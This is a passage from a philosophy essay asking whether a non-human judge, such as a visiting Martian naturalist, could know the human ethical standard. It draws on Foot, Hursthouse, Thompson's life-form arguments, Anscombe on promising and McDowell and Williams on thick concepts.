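Counting cases wouldn't settle it either, because natural-historical judgements don't depend on majorities. Woodcock uses the emu to show the difficulty this creates when a kind is changing. An emu with unusually small wings looks defective as long as observers think of emus as flying birds. Once they regard the emu as a flightless bird, the small wings are a sensible use of limited resources. Similarly, an observer who went by local custom would have recorded a defect in someone who refused to own slaves in a society where every respectable family did, and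 it's hard to see how observing more of that custom would have corrected the observer's mistake.

### Hursthouse's four ends

Hursthouse tries to say more exactly what observers look for when they evaluate a living thing. On her account, social animals have four natural ends:

- the survival of the individual, an end that plants have too;
- the continuance of the species, another end that plants have;
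- characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, which requires at least a simple psychology;
- the good functioning of the social group.

A group functions well, in her sense, when living in it helps its members achieve the other three ends. A wolf's behaviour has to fit a life that serves all four ends together, so an observer couldn't call a habit good merely because it helped one wolf to eat.

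Human beings are social animals and have the same four ends. Hursthouse denies that reason adds a fifth, such as contemplation or preparing the soul for an afterlife. According to Settegast, reason makes the means to these ends less fixed. Within other species, members achieve their ends in much the same way, and an observer can list the stages of their lives. Human beings raise children, amuse themselves and organise their groups in so many ways that Hursthouse thinks it hopeless to list the characteristic ones, apart from a few commonplaces. People can also criticise an arrangement they find unsatisfactory and do something else.

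She therefore describes human beings differently. They characteristically live in a "rational way", which is "any way that we can rightly see as good". The word "rightly" means that someone has to judge whether people are correct to see their way of living as good. Without it, a good survey could establish how human beings characteristically live, and George, who sees plenty of reason to stab his enemies, would be living in a characteristically human way. An observer can record that the families in a certain valley leave all their land to the eldest son, and that they think keeping the farm whole is a good reason to do so. But before she can add this to the natural history of human beings, in Hursthouse's sense, she has to judge whether it really is a good reason.

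The four ends give some guidance, since a custom that left most infants dead and most adults in pain would plainly fail. But people can pursue survival, children, pleasure and a strong community by decent or indecent means, and Hursthouse accepts that the ends can conflict in human life. Settegast says Hursthouse never meant the ends as a procedure for testing ethical beliefs one at a time.

The philosopher John Hare puts the difficulty as a dilemma, summarised in Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.4.3, "The Good Promise-Keeper"*. If people use ethical principles to select facts about human nature before deriving anything from those facts, they have already assumed some ethics. If they don't, any typical trait that serves the four ends counts as a virtue, and nothing follows about moral goodness. Hare prefers to say that most of what people think makes a human life good comes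 from their ideals, and that the four ends only limit which ideals they can have.

Hursthouse doesn't mind assuming some ethics from the start. She agrees with McDowell that people can examine their ethical beliefs only from within the outlook they already have. She borrows the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who rebuild their ship at sea, one plank at a time. They can eventually replace every plank, but they have to keep the ship afloat while they do it.

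If she is right, premise 3 requires much more of an outsider than it first seemed to. To know the human life form, a judge would need to know what counts as a good reason for a human being, which would require a decent ethical outlook, or at least a very good command of one. But having an ethical outlook isn't the same as being human. Even if humans have to revise their ethical outlook from within, as Neurath's sailors have to repair their ship while aboard it, it is a separate question whether an outsider could identify that outlook's faults.

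A dispute between Hursthouse and the philosopher Bernard Williams suggests one way the person on the shore might go wrong. Williams thought that evolution had left human beings with a jumble of needs and capacities, and that human history made it unlikely that these would ever fit together into a good life. Hursthouse replies that nobody reads this history neutrally, because anyone who thinks seriously about what to do already assumes that a good human life is possible. Otherwise there would be no point in thinking about it. An outsider has no human life to plan, so it is under less pressure to make that assumption. It might read the same history, decide that human flourishing is a myth, and treat people's efforts to live well as a kind of confusion. It could avoid this mistake by taking into account that the people it judges have to make the assumption, but it would need to understand why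 they do.

### A visiting naturalist and a broken promise

Suppose a naturalist arrives from another planet, where her kind live alone and never make promises. While she is studying a village, Tomas asks his neighbour Marta to drive him to hospital on Thursday for an operation. Marta nods. On Thursday she goes to a furniture sale instead, and Tomas misses his operation. The naturalist wants to know whether Marta did anything wrong.

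She starts by watching, which teaches her a good deal. She sees the nod, the empty driveway and the angry neighbour. She also notices that villagers react differently depending on how an expectation was raised. If someone forecasts rain and the day stays dry, nobody holds it against him. If someone mentions that he expects to be in town on Thursday and then stays at home, people may be annoyed, but they don't usually say that he has wronged them, whereas they do say this after a nod like Marta's.

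None of this explains what the nod meant. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe found the difficulty in David Hume's work, and *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity* (Nieswandt 2016) reconstructs it. Villagers tell the naturalist that Marta broke a promise. She asks what a promise is, and they say it is a sign that makes it wrong not to do what one has said. She asks what sort of wrong this is, and they say it is the wrong of breaking a promise.

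Anscombe invents a word to show that this way of explaining promising is circular. Suppose Marta "blipped" that she would drive Tomas. If she then doesn't drive him, she commits an offence, and the offence is going against a blip. A listener who didn't already know what promising was would learn nothing from this explanation.

A general theory of right and wrong wouldn't get the naturalist out of the circle. Even if she decided that wrong acts are those that don't aim at the greatest good of the greatest number, she would still have to find out why going against a blip is such an act when merely changing an announced plan often isn't.

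On Nieswandt's reading, Anscombe's solution is to describe the practice to which promises belong. Nobody can explain check without mentioning chess, but this isn't mysterious, because the rule about check is one of the rules that make up the game. The naturalist can approach promising in the same way. She finds out which signs count, that Tomas could have released Marta, and that villagers don't hold people to promises made at gunpoint. She can then say that by the rules of the practice Marta had to drive him and didn't. She can learn this largely by observing people and asking them questions, just as someone who has never played chess can point out an illegal move.

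So far she has found only a broken rule, and a village's rules can be silly. To find a natural defect, she has to connect promising with what human beings need. She can do this with Anscombe's idea of an *Aristotelian necessity*. Clewell (2011), in *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, describes such a necessity as something a thing needs to succeed as the type of thing it is. Bees need a colony in this sense. Foot applies the idea to human beings, who depend on each other so heavily that they can't flourish without such things as telling the truth and keeping promises.

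Anscombe's explanation of the need for promising begins with how hard it is to get other people to do things. Pushing a man can make him fall over, but it isn't a useful way to make his hand write a letter. Tomas can't force Marta to drive, and he can't count on her being fond of him. He also needs to know on Monday what she will do on Thursday, so that he can tell the hospital he is coming. A promise gives him something to rely on. Nieswandt stresses that this involves two separate explanations. Marta has to drive Tomas because she promised, and that necessity exists only within the practice of promising. Human beings need the practice because of what they are like, not because any village decided it.

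Observation works fairly well for this part of the argument. The naturalist can see that human beings plan ahead, fall ill and need help from people who don't love them, and what happens in places where nobody keeps promises. This is much like finding out what roots do for an oak. She has to assume, rather than observe, that getting an operation one needs and being able to trust one's neighbours are part of living well, but few people would dispute that.

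A successful con man is harder for the naturalist to judge. He lives by breaking promises, as George lives by crime, and she can observe that this works only while most people keep their word. But male lions eat what lionesses catch, and Levy thinks that on Foot's principles this doesn't make them bad lions. The naturalist therefore needs a reason to judge the con man differently, such as that he treats people unfairly, and she won't find it by observing who depends on whom.

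Observation is also not enough when the naturalist moves from judging the practice of promising to judging Marta. People need promising even though they sometimes have good reason to break a promise. If Marta had stayed at home because her son was struggling to breathe, she would have broken the same promise, and Tomas would have missed the same operation, but there might have been nothing wrong with her will. The naturalist can record that these villagers excuse people for sick children and not for cheap sofas. Perhaps the villagers across the river also excuse people who have a feast to attend. She can learn from her records what each village accepts, but not which village is right. Foot held that judging what practical reason requires means weighing very different kinds of considerations against each other, including moral and non-moral ones, and the naturalist has to do this weighing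 herself.

The naturalist can judge the case in which Marta missed the drive for a furniture sale. The operation affects Tomas's survival and his freedom from pain, and the sale affects nothing comparable. The naturalist can say that Marta gave too little weight to her promise and to how much Tomas needed her, which is the right verdict for the right reasons. But suppose that Marta missed the drive for the only audition she was ever likely to get, and that Tomas could have had the operation a week later. The four ends don't decide that case, and sensible human judges would disagree about it. A competent judge has to be reliable in disputed cases too, so the naturalist's success with the furniture sale is only modest evidence that she is competent.

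### Judging without being subject to the standard

The naturalist's own kind live alone, so the human standard for promises may not apply to her. Woodcock discusses cases like hers when he asks whom the human standard binds. If moral norms belong to the human life form, they don't directly apply to Martians or elves, however well these creatures reason. Neo-Aristotelians could say that the norms bind every creature capable of practical reason, but then human nature would no longer matter and their theory would become a version of Kant's. Woodcock thinks they do better to say that each rational species has its own norms, which probably overlap where the species live in similar ways. On that view, the naturalist might do nothing wrong by the standard of her own kind if she never kept her word.

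Woodcock discusses whom the standard binds and draws no conclusion about outsiders as judges. But the case against Marta rested on facts about Marta, Tomas and human beings, not on what the naturalist owes to anyone. Suppose the naturalist turned out to be a human anthropologist who had lost her memory. She would have been subject to the standard all along, but her verdict on Marta would have the same support as before.

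Being subject to the standard doesn't make someone a good judge of it either. Woodcock's main example is Francis Dolarhyde, the serial murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon*, who believes he has stopped being a man and is becoming something greater, and that his victims matter no more than ants or slugs. Woodcock argues that neo-Aristotelians have trouble explaining why the human standard still binds him. They could point to his genes, but elsewhere they deny that such biological facts are decisive. If they say instead that people determine their own life form by interpreting themselves, Dolarhyde can interpret himself as a dragon.

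In a note, Woodcock anticipates the reply that communities rely on specialists to discover a species' norms, as they rely on trained biologists to study the life cycle of the alpine pika, a small relative of the rabbit. On this reply, there is no reason to think that Dolarhyde is the right kind of specialist to determine the norms of his own life form. Woodcock has in mind specialists within the human community, so the reply doesn't by itself imply that a non-human could be one. But it treats competence as a matter of training rather than membership, and the biologists in the comparison study a species other than their own.

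## Whether the human standard is known only from within

A biologist who studies pikas has to learn about them from outside. But she is human herself, and Thompson thinks this gives her a way of knowing about human beings that she lacks with pikas. If this is the only way to know what makes a human will good, then the argument from the wolf fails at premise 3, because a judge would need to have the human life form to be competent.

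Thompson's case is in *Apprehending Human Form*, and it starts with an invented jellyfish.

### The umbrella jelly

A jellyfish expert working on a distant reef finds a tiny jellyfish with too many mouths, stubby tentacles and a very thin bell that spreads over the rest of it like an umbrella. She takes it for a deformed cross jelly, a species she knows, and wonders whether a pollutant stunted it. Then she finds more of them, and later a whole population on another reef, many miles south and too far for any such pollutant to reach. She decides that it is a new species, names it the umbrella jelly, and starts writing a monograph.

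Thompson lists five types of judgment that she can now make:

- This animal is an umbrella jelly.
- The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles.
- This one is swimming upwards, not drifting on a current.
- This one is defective, because it has lost a tentacle.
- In general, an umbrella jelly with a missing tentacle is defective in that respect.

If the first specimen had been a cross jelly, the jellyfish expert would have been right to call it badly deformed. She corrected that judgment by looking at more jellies, and everything else in her monograph also rests on observation. Thompson grants that much knowledge about human beings does too. A dentist knows human teeth this way, and presumably a Martian could learn about them in the same way.

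### Knowing without looking

Thompson rejects the view that all knowledge of living things comes from observation, although such examples could easily suggest it. He calls this view empiricism and divides it into five theses, none of which he accepts.

| Empiricist thesis | Thompson's counter-thesis |
|---|---|
| The concept of a life form comes from experience. | The concept is a priori, meaning that nobody derives it from experience. It may even belong to logic. |
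| Concepts of particular life forms, such as *white oak* or *human*, always depend on observation. | Human beings have an a priori concept of their own life form. |
| Every thought about an individual organism rests in the end on observation. | A mature human being can think about one organism, herself, without relying on observation. |
| People can learn facts about an individual organism only by observation. | People sometimes know such facts about themselves without observation. |
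| People can learn what a life form is like only by observation. | Human beings know some general facts about the human life form without observing its members. |

His argument about the general concept of a life form gives human judges no advantage. The jellyfish expert saw the dangling threads as tentacles, not parasites or waste, from her first glimpse, so she can't have derived the concept from earlier observations that didn't use it. The same is true of any judge, human or not, that can recognise living things.

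If observers bring this concept with them, they may be reading life forms into nature rather than finding them there. The philosopher Tim Lewens has proposed a view along these lines, which Lockhart and Lott call Kantian projectivism about life forms. If it is right, a Martian might read a different standard into human beings. Lockhart and Lott raise a problem for this view and argue that the Aristotelian view is probably better.

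The concept *human* does seem to give insiders an advantage. Someone who thinks "I have a wounded knee" doesn't first have to identify herself, because "I" refers to whoever is thinking the thought. She can think of "my life form" just as directly. Thompson suggests that *human* likewise refers to the life form of whoever uses it. A Martian could have the same concept, but he would use it to think about Martians. To think about human beings, he would need a different concept, based on observation, like our concept of a pika. But this difference in how the two judges pick out their subject doesn't limit what they can find out about it, just as one person can think of a building as "my house" and another as "the house on the corner" and both can know that the roof leaks.

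Thompson considers whether a thinker might have no life form, and dismisses the idea because thinking and speaking are themselves phenomena of life. Without a life form, he says, there is only a pile of electrochemical connections. On this view, if an AI system isn't alive, it doesn't think and so can't judge anything, a problem that Martians don't have. That would exclude it as a judge of oaks as much as of people, so the problem isn't specific to the human standard. Someone who believes that a machine could think without being alive will reject Thompson's premise, and Thompson gives little argument for it beyond comparing thinking and speaking with other vital processes such as eating and breathing.

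For facts about individuals, Thompson uses an example of the kind that Anscombe made familiar. A man gets up from the kitchen table to put his camera away upstairs. He knows what he is doing as he leaves the table, although there has been almost nothing to observe yet. He can be wrong, for instance if the house has no second floor, but he is usually right, and he doesn't find out by watching himself. Someone who later sees him on the stairs with the camera learns the same fact by observation. Thompson says there are "two forms of knowledge, but not two things known".

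Thompson then argues that a person who is in pain can infer that human beings are capable of pain. An individual can't feel pain if its life form lacks that capacity, just as a man who has never learned to calculate can't suddenly do long division, whatever he writes down. So human beings can learn, by reflecting on their own case, that their kind feels pain and thinks. A Martian would have to learn this by observing them through a telescope, but Thompson says the Martian would discover the same facts.

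On the argument so far, the outsider can gain the same knowledge, but more slowly. Thompson is mainly interested in ethics, however, where he makes a stronger claim.

### What a Martian could find out about justice

Thompson has names for the three claims that he separates in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*: logical, local and substantive Footianism.

Logical Footianism concerns possible creatures, which might differ in what counts as reasoning well. Thompson thinks two claims about all such creatures are false. A follower of Hume might claim that none of them could reason except about how to get what it wants, and Kant thought that any of them able to reason about action must also be able to act on a universal law. A Martian wouldn't need to observe human beings to judge these claims, since observing human beings couldn't settle them. *Apprehending Human Form* describes this part of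 the theory as logical analysis, which even very alien intelligent creatures could accept without alteration.

Local Footianism is the claim that human beings act on some considerations besides how to get what they already want. Thompson compares this with the suggestion that human languages characteristically have a first person. The idea of a language doesn't require one, so a linguist would have to look at what people say. Likewise, a Martian couldn't deduce how human beings reason from the idea of reasoning, and would have to observe them. He would see people call each other's choices unreasonable, and advise against them, without closely studying what the other person wants. If he suspected that people keep promises only to protect their reputations, he could test this by looking for cases where reputation isn't at stake, such as a promise made to a dying neighbour with nobody else in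 the room.

The Martian would then know that human beings often act on such considerations. Foot also needs it to be true that they have reason to, and Thompson argues for this from appearances. He argues that such thoughts could be true of some creature and that we constantly have them about each other, and he asks what reason there is to think they are all false. A Martian can follow this argument if he is willing to treat how things seem to human beings as evidence.

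Substantive Footianism adds that these considerations include justice, benevolence and prudence. Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias*, could accept the other two claims and reject this one. He says justice is a convention that puts strong people under a spell. Thompson says that the soundness of justice in human beings is "not something we properly discover from a close study of human life", and that it has to be "given to us from inside".

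His reason is that human beings generally take justice to give them reasons, and that this is part of what makes them the kind of creature they are. So their thinking that justice gives them reasons is part of what makes it true. The number of tentacles on a jelly, by contrast, doesn't depend on what any jelly thinks.

### An extra route, or the only one?

Thompson claims that knowledge of the human standard comes from inside. He may mean that human beings can get it this way as well as by observation, or that it can be had only from inside. Only the second reading would prevent a Martian from having it, and Thompson's writings don't settle which he means.

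Thompson offers some support for excluding non-human judges. He says that we have "no way of judging" which practical thoughts and which upbringings are sound in a human being, except by applying our own basic judgments about what makes sense and what counts as a reason. But he is talking about human beings, who already have these judgments and can't set them aside. He doesn't discuss what a creature without them could do.

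Thompson's remarks about Martian ethics suggest the opposite. He thinks Callicles might be exactly right about Martians, whose lives might have no place for justice. He says we don't know, and that we have no more insight into what would count as a reason for a Martian than into what would count as good eyesight in one. But a jellyfish expert would know how to investigate what good eyesight is in an unfamiliar animal. If the comparison is exact, we are ignorant of Martian virtue only because we have never studied Martians.

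His argument from how human beings think also doesn't support excluding a non-human judge. The man with the camera makes it true that he is going upstairs, but other people can still see him do it. Certain pieces of paper are money because people treat them as money, and a visitor can find out which ones. If human thinking is part of what makes justice a virtue in human beings, then some of what makes it a virtue is publicly visible in courts, quarrels and apologies.

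Another of Thompson's examples makes it look very odd to exclude all non-human judges. Philosophers sometimes imagine "twin humans", who live on another planet and resemble us in every respect but have a separate origin. Thompson counts them as a different life form, so what a twin human knows from within is about twin humans. Suppose she lands on Earth, sees that people here are just like the people at home, and judges Marta as she would judge a neighbour. She would get every verdict right, and it's hard to believe that she wouldn't know it was right. She would have combined knowledge of her own form from within with observation of ours. Having the human life form therefore can't be a strict requirement, though the example doesn't show how well a less similar creature would judge.

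The best case for excluding a non-human judge comes from the difficulty that George the gang member raised for an observer. Human beings also take insults as a reason to hit people, and they favour their cousins when handing out jobs. They use their own practical judgment to tell which of their common ways of reasoning are sound. A Martian with no judgment of his own about such matters would seem to have no way to tell.

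### A bloody history

A non-human judge might try to learn the human standard from human history. That history contains so much massacre, slavery and fraud that the judge could conclude that justice isn't part of the human life form, and that Foot's followers are too hopeful about people.

Thompson answers this in a note, using the example of the umbrella jelly. According to the monograph, the jelly lays hundreds of eggs, and the egg becomes a polyp and then a medusa, the swimming adult. Yet the population has stayed roughly level for generations. If each female laid 500 eggs, about two would grow up, and the other 498 would starve, get eaten or be thrown against the rocks. So the monograph describes a development that almost no egg completes, yet nobody thinks the expert who wrote it is being sentimental.

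A long record of injustice therefore doesn't refute the claim that justice belongs to human practical reason. Thompson stresses that this follows from the logical form of such claims, not from how we know them, so a Martian can use this point as well as we can.

But the same point can be used to defend Callicles. If a great deal of injustice doesn't show that justice is foreign to human beings, a great deal of kindness doesn't show that he is wrong about the strong. The expert didn't have to rely on frequency, because the rare egg that grows up explains why there are still jellies on the reef. A Martian can explain promising in the same way, since human beings depend so heavily on other people's future help. He will find it harder to show that human life goes on *because* of justice in general, since empires founded on conquest have also fed their citizens and raised children for centuries.

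An example in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) helps explain why the record of human conduct doesn't worry Thompson. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list wouldn't fix it. If the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in his notes. On Thompson's view, a person's knowledge of what justice requires is like the shopping list, so when people act unjustly, the fault is in what they did. An observer who only records human conduct has just the detective's notes. But the detective could ask to see the list, and an observer could likewise ask people what justice requires.

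### The linguist and her informants

Thompson compares the jellyfish monograph to a grammar. A linguist also makes general statements that aren't about any particular moment and tries to join them into a system. Part of her task, he says, is to put into words what her informants already know as competent speakers.

Speakers don't get this knowledge by observing themselves. People who grew up with English say "a big red barn" and balk at "a red big barn", and most of them have never noticed that they put size before colour. A linguist who grew up speaking something else can work out the rule by asking which phrases sound wrong. Thompson uses the comparison to explain what a life form is, and draws no conclusion from it about alien judges. But if an outsider can state what speakers know from within, perhaps the naturalist who visited Marta's village could do the same for promising, by questioning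 the villagers about one case after another. (For an AI system, human writing might take the place of the interviews.)

A sceptic will say that the naturalist's interviews tell her only what the villagers believe, and they could believe that Marta wronged Tomas when she didn't. In grammar, this kind of mistake is hardly possible, because if competent speakers agree that a phrase is wrong, then it is wrong in their dialect. If ethics were like this, the interviews would be all the naturalist needed, but a village that approved of slavery couldn't be mistaken about it. Thompson has to allow for such mistakes, since he thinks that a bad upbringing can distort people's practical judgment.

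Even when the linguist he describes knows what her informants' sentences mean, she can say whether their statements are true only if she also knows about the matter under discussion. When an informant says that snow is falling, she has to look out of the window. Suppose the naturalist has learned exactly what the villagers mean by "wronged". If their verdicts are like statements about snow, she still needs some way to check whether Marta wronged Tomas, and according to Thompson, human beings have only their own practical judgment to check it with.

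The naturalist could trust the villagers' judgment. Most people know that smoking causes cancer although they have never examined the evidence. Researchers found it out, and other people have good reason to believe them. These people know the fact itself and not just the researchers' opinions, even though their knowledge depends on someone else's work. In the same way, if the naturalist has good reason to think the villagers reliable about promises, she can know that Marta wronged Tomas. But she can't go further than they can. They agree about the case where Marta missed the drive for the furniture sale, but they would have disagreed if she had missed it for the audition. The naturalist would then have been no better able to tell who was right than a patient whose doctors disagree. Competence includes judging disputed cases, so a judge who depends on others in this way falls short of it.

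A good linguist comes to depend less on speakers. After enough questioning, she can predict how they will react to a sentence nobody has said before, and then check her prediction. She also learns not to take their word for everything, since a man may insist that he never says "gonna" and then say it a minute later. The naturalist could test herself too, by predicting what the villagers would say about a new sort of broken promise, and why, after they had thought it over. If she kept succeeding, it would be hard to name a fact about their practice of promising that she had missed. She would just know it differently, like the person who sees the man on the stairs with his camera. Unlike the villagers' knowledge, hers also needn't guide what she does.

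Her successful predictions wouldn't show that the villagers were right, and if they were wrong she might reproduce their mistakes. But she could also discover some of those mistakes. Suppose she notices that the villagers readily excuse men who break promises to women, but hardly ever excuse women who break promises to men. She asks them why, and none of the reasons they give justifies the difference. Using only their own principles, she may have found an injustice they had overlooked. How far such corrections can go depends on how good the villagers' principles are.

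### Knowledge or shared prejudice?

The villagers have a version of this problem too. Thompson calls basic thoughts about justice "self-validating" and holds that our confidence in them has to be "groundless" at a certain level. He adds that the same would be true of a species for which Callicles was right, if such a species is possible. Its members would think it sound for the strong to take what they want, and they would be right about their own species, partly because they thought so.

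It is unclear how a human being could tell whether justice is sound in human beings and Callicles is defective, or whether human beings are a Calliclean species, most of whom were talked into justice as children. Someone with a normal upbringing would feel equally sure of justice in either case. Callicles is as human as Foot, and if each of them consults what they know from within, they will reach opposite answers.

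The man with the camera makes it true that he is going upstairs, whatever anyone else thinks. But one person's conviction can't make justice a virtue in human beings, because the conviction has to be characteristic of the kind. Someone who holds it therefore has to assume that she is a sound example of the kind. Thompson admits that each person's basic judgments come from her own upbringing and reflection, and that they have the status he describes only if all has gone well with her, "improbably enough". He also grants that individuals often lack some of this knowledge, just as they often lack some teeth.

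*Ethical Naturalism and the Justification of Claims about Human Form* (2016) presses the objection against Thompson and John Hacker-Wright, another defender of Foot. Both hold that Foot is not trying to justify a particular conception of what is sound in human beings. On their reading, she supports her view of what is characteristically human with moral norms that people accept without further grounds. The article treats this as a weakness and argues that a defender of natural goodness has to explain how people could be *justified* in their confidence.

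Thompson and Hacker-Wright have a fair answer to critics who say Foot's proof of justice fails, since on their reading she never offered one. They can add that nobody else does better. Someone who says that the only good reasons are about getting what one wants is also relying on an unproven norm. But this won't satisfy a person who wants to know whether her own convictions are knowledge or just what her village happens to think, because the lack of proof on the critics' side doesn't make those convictions any more reliable.

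The article's own solution is coherentism, the view that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together, without resting on any that are certain. Outsiders should welcome this, because they can check whether beliefs fit together without holding them. A judge doesn't need a human upbringing to see that "people are entitled to what they produce" conflicts with taking a slave's harvest. Unfortunately, people who benefit from a prejudice are good at making it fit with their other beliefs. Defenders of slavery said that slaves couldn't look after themselves, which made the defenders' beliefs more coherent. That claim was false, and an observer could have shown this without using any moral premise. But if a prejudice depends on no factual mistake and contradicts nothing else that people believe, neither a human nor a non-human judge can expose it by checking for coherence.

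Lott's *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form* (2012) answers an earlier objection that empirical research makes it naive to suppose that justice is naturally good in human beings and injustice a natural defect. Lott replies that the objectors wrongly look to science for knowledge of human goodness, which belongs to the practically wise person and resembles the know-how of a skilled craftsperson. This also suggests a reply to the worry about prejudice. A carpenter can tell that a joint is too loose without deriving it from physics, and we don't call her judgment a prejudice merely because she can't prove it.

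However, if a carpenter is wrong about her joints, a chair will eventually collapse, whatever she thinks of her skill. Unjust arrangements sometimes collapse too, but others last for centuries and suit the people who run them. To say that such an arrangement has turned out badly, a person already has to judge it as a wise person would. That person also can't identify wise people by checking their verdicts without knowing which verdicts are correct.

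The craft comparison makes the line between human beings and outsiders less sharp. People become carpenters by training, and most never do. If knowledge of the human form belongs to people with practical wisdom, many human beings lack much of it and have to rely on someone else's judgment, as the naturalist does. Lott also connects this knowledge with the Aristotelian idea that human beings live by an understanding of their own form, and the naturalist doesn't live by an understanding of the human form. She might be more like a furniture inspector who has never made a chair and can find loose joints, but who probably learned what to look for from carpenters.

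## Applying a standard without accepting it

A furniture inspector can do her job well without wanting a chair. Perhaps a judge of people could similarly say what loyalty requires without caring about loyalty. Such a judge wouldn't participate in human ethics in the first sense, because she wouldn't accept its standards as her own.

But "loose" and "loyal" are different sorts of word. Calling a joint loose only describes it, and a clown who wanted his chair to collapse would be pleased to hear it. Calling the son callous both describes how he treated his father and condemns him for it. Bernard Williams called such concepts *thick* in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Other examples are cruel, brave and chaste. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains that, for Williams, they guide action and the world guides them. Calling an act cruel usually indicates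 a reason against doing it, but the facts also have to fit the word. A man who never made an agreement can't have been unfaithful to it. *Thin* concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate without describing much.

If a thick concept contains an evaluation, a judge who doesn't share the evaluation might be unable to use the concept properly. In *Thick Evaluation*, Kirchin (2017) quotes Williams's recollection of a 1950s seminar where Foot and the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch proposed that nobody could pick up an evaluative concept without sharing its "evaluative interest". Williams called the idea Wittgensteinian, and Queloz and Krishnan, in *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein*, trace his curiosity about the point of thick concepts to Wittgenstein as well.

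### McDowell's argument

The best-known argument for the idea is in McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). Applied to loyalty, it goes roughly like this:

1. The acts that people rightly call loyal share no pattern that anyone could pick out in purely descriptive terms.
2. To apply "loyal" correctly to new cases, a judge has to grasp some pattern in the cases.
3. So a judge who had only descriptive terms couldn't apply the word correctly to new cases.
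4. Only someone who sees the evaluative point of loyal acts, meaning why people value them, can see what they have in common.
5. So a judge who doesn't see the point of loyalty can't master the word.

Philosophers call premise 1 *shapelessness*. Kirchin supports it with the example of a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder even if it is bad for her teeth. Loyalty seems to work the same way. A man can be loyal by keeping his friend's secret, or by telling it to a paramedic who needs to know it. Kirchin calls this difficulty "outrunning". Any list of descriptive features compiled from past cases may misclassify a new one.

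McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, not writing about non-human judges. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes and don't state facts, so they wanted to separate the descriptive part of a word like "cruel" from the attitude. Later philosophers have used McDowell's argument to argue that no thick concept can be split into a description and a thin evaluation. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, thinks it fails as a general argument for that conclusion, and points out that McDowell's remarks concern every kind of evaluation.

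The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason why a description might not be enough to apply "chaste" correctly. Suppose the word combines some description with "morally good", and moral goodness is a real property that helps determine which people are chaste. Someone with only the description would then misapply the word, as McDowell says, because she would also need a grasp of moral goodness. But she wouldn't need a special feeling for chastity. So even if McDowell is right that description isn't enough, a judge may not need to enter into the outlook behind each separate concept.

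### Could a judge learn the pattern anyway?

Premise 1 is the easiest to doubt. Roberts notes that most philosophers who study the nature of ethics think that things have their evaluative features because of their non-evaluative ones. If two acts were alike in every other way, including what the people did, knew and intended, it would be very odd for only one of them to be loyal. So perhaps there is a descriptive pattern, but an extremely complicated one.

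The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* compares words like "loyal" with "water". All water is H2O, but that isn't part of what the word "water" means, and people had to discover it. Similarly, loyal acts might have something descriptive in common that no English speaker could state. A judge who saw enough examples might learn to recognize it, perhaps without being able to state it either.

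Kirchin argues that if the number of ways for an act to be kind is finite, however large, a diligent outsider with enough time could in principle list them all. Defenders of McDowell's argument therefore need the number to be infinite. The only support Kirchin can find for this is examples like the chocolate. He thinks these suggest an endless series only to people who already assume that descriptive lists must fail, so the argument begs the question. He concludes only that we are justified in supposing that evaluative concepts *could* be shapeless.

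McDowell could answer that a judge can't learn from a long list of examples alone how to apply the word "loyal" to new cases. Any new case resembles some loyal acts in some respects and some disloyal acts in others, and the judge has to know which resemblances matter. Children learn the word from fairly few examples, but they already want friends and hate it when friends let them down, which helps them notice the right features. A learner without these concerns would have the same examples but wouldn't know which features to carry over.

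But if a learner of this kind kept getting new cases right and could say what mattered in each, McDowell might conclude that it had come to see the point of loyalty after all. Kirchin mentions a similar reply to the case of an outsider who succeeds by imagining how the insiders think. A defender of McDowell can say that she was probably never very different from them and is becoming an insider. Such replies protect McDowell's argument, but if getting new cases right shows that a judge sees the point, nobody can use the argument to show in advance that a particular judge, human or not, will get them wrong.

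A judge who relied on the list alone wouldn't be a competent judge of loyalty, even if the list were perfect, because competence also requires the right reasons. She might know that telling the paramedic is on the list of loyal acts without knowing that it is there because the friend's life matters more than his secret. Kirchin thinks it would be unfair to demand this explanation in the dispute about descriptive patterns, because that dispute is only about whether she could match the insiders' use of the word.

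### Williams's observer

If McDowell's argument works, a judge has to *see* the point of loyalty, but it doesn't follow that she has to accept it. Williams accepted the argument and still thought that an anthropologist could understand a community whose values she didn't share, as long as she could "grasp imaginatively" the point of its concepts. Even if she finds the community's sexual morality absurd, she can imagine caring about what its members care about, and so work out whom they would call chaste, including in cases new to both her and them.

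People often do this with concepts they reject. Kirchin discusses an example in which Huey and Dewey argue about whether something is lewd. Louie refuses to join in because he sees nothing wrong with sexual display and doesn't want to talk in those terms. His refusal is an objection only because he understands which things the word "lewd" covers and what criticism it expresses.

The philosopher A. W. Moore distinguishes two ways of understanding a thick concept. Someone with a *disengaged* grasp, like Louie's grasp of "lewd", can tell when the concept correctly applies and can understand the people who apply it. Someone with an *engaged* grasp can do this too, and is also prepared to use the concept herself because she shares the concerns that give it its point.

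The anthropologist can recognise other people's judgments as knowledge without being willing to make them herself. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, offers a comparison. Before 1969, people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, and why, but we can't truthfully say the same thing now, because we live at a different time. The anthropologist's position differs from the community's in a similar way, but the difference is ethical rather than temporal. Moore adds that the anthropologist may only ever *mention* the community's concepts, as someone mentions the word "cats" when saying that it has four letters.

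A critic could object that if the anthropologist only mentions the concept, she may not be judging whether a woman is chaste, only whether "chaste" is the right word for people who have that outlook. Moore holds that nobody can use a thick concept without taking on practical commitments. But he also says that what the anthropologist learns entails, in some sense, that the community's judgments are true. So a judge with a disengaged grasp of "callous" could know that the people who call the son callous are right. She might be unwilling to call him callous in her own voice, but she would not be mistaken about him.

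### How much sympathy does the observer need?

Kirchin points out that "sharing the evaluative interest" of a concept could mean either agreeing with the particular evaluation or having some more general concern that the concept expresses. He thinks an observer needs only the general concern.

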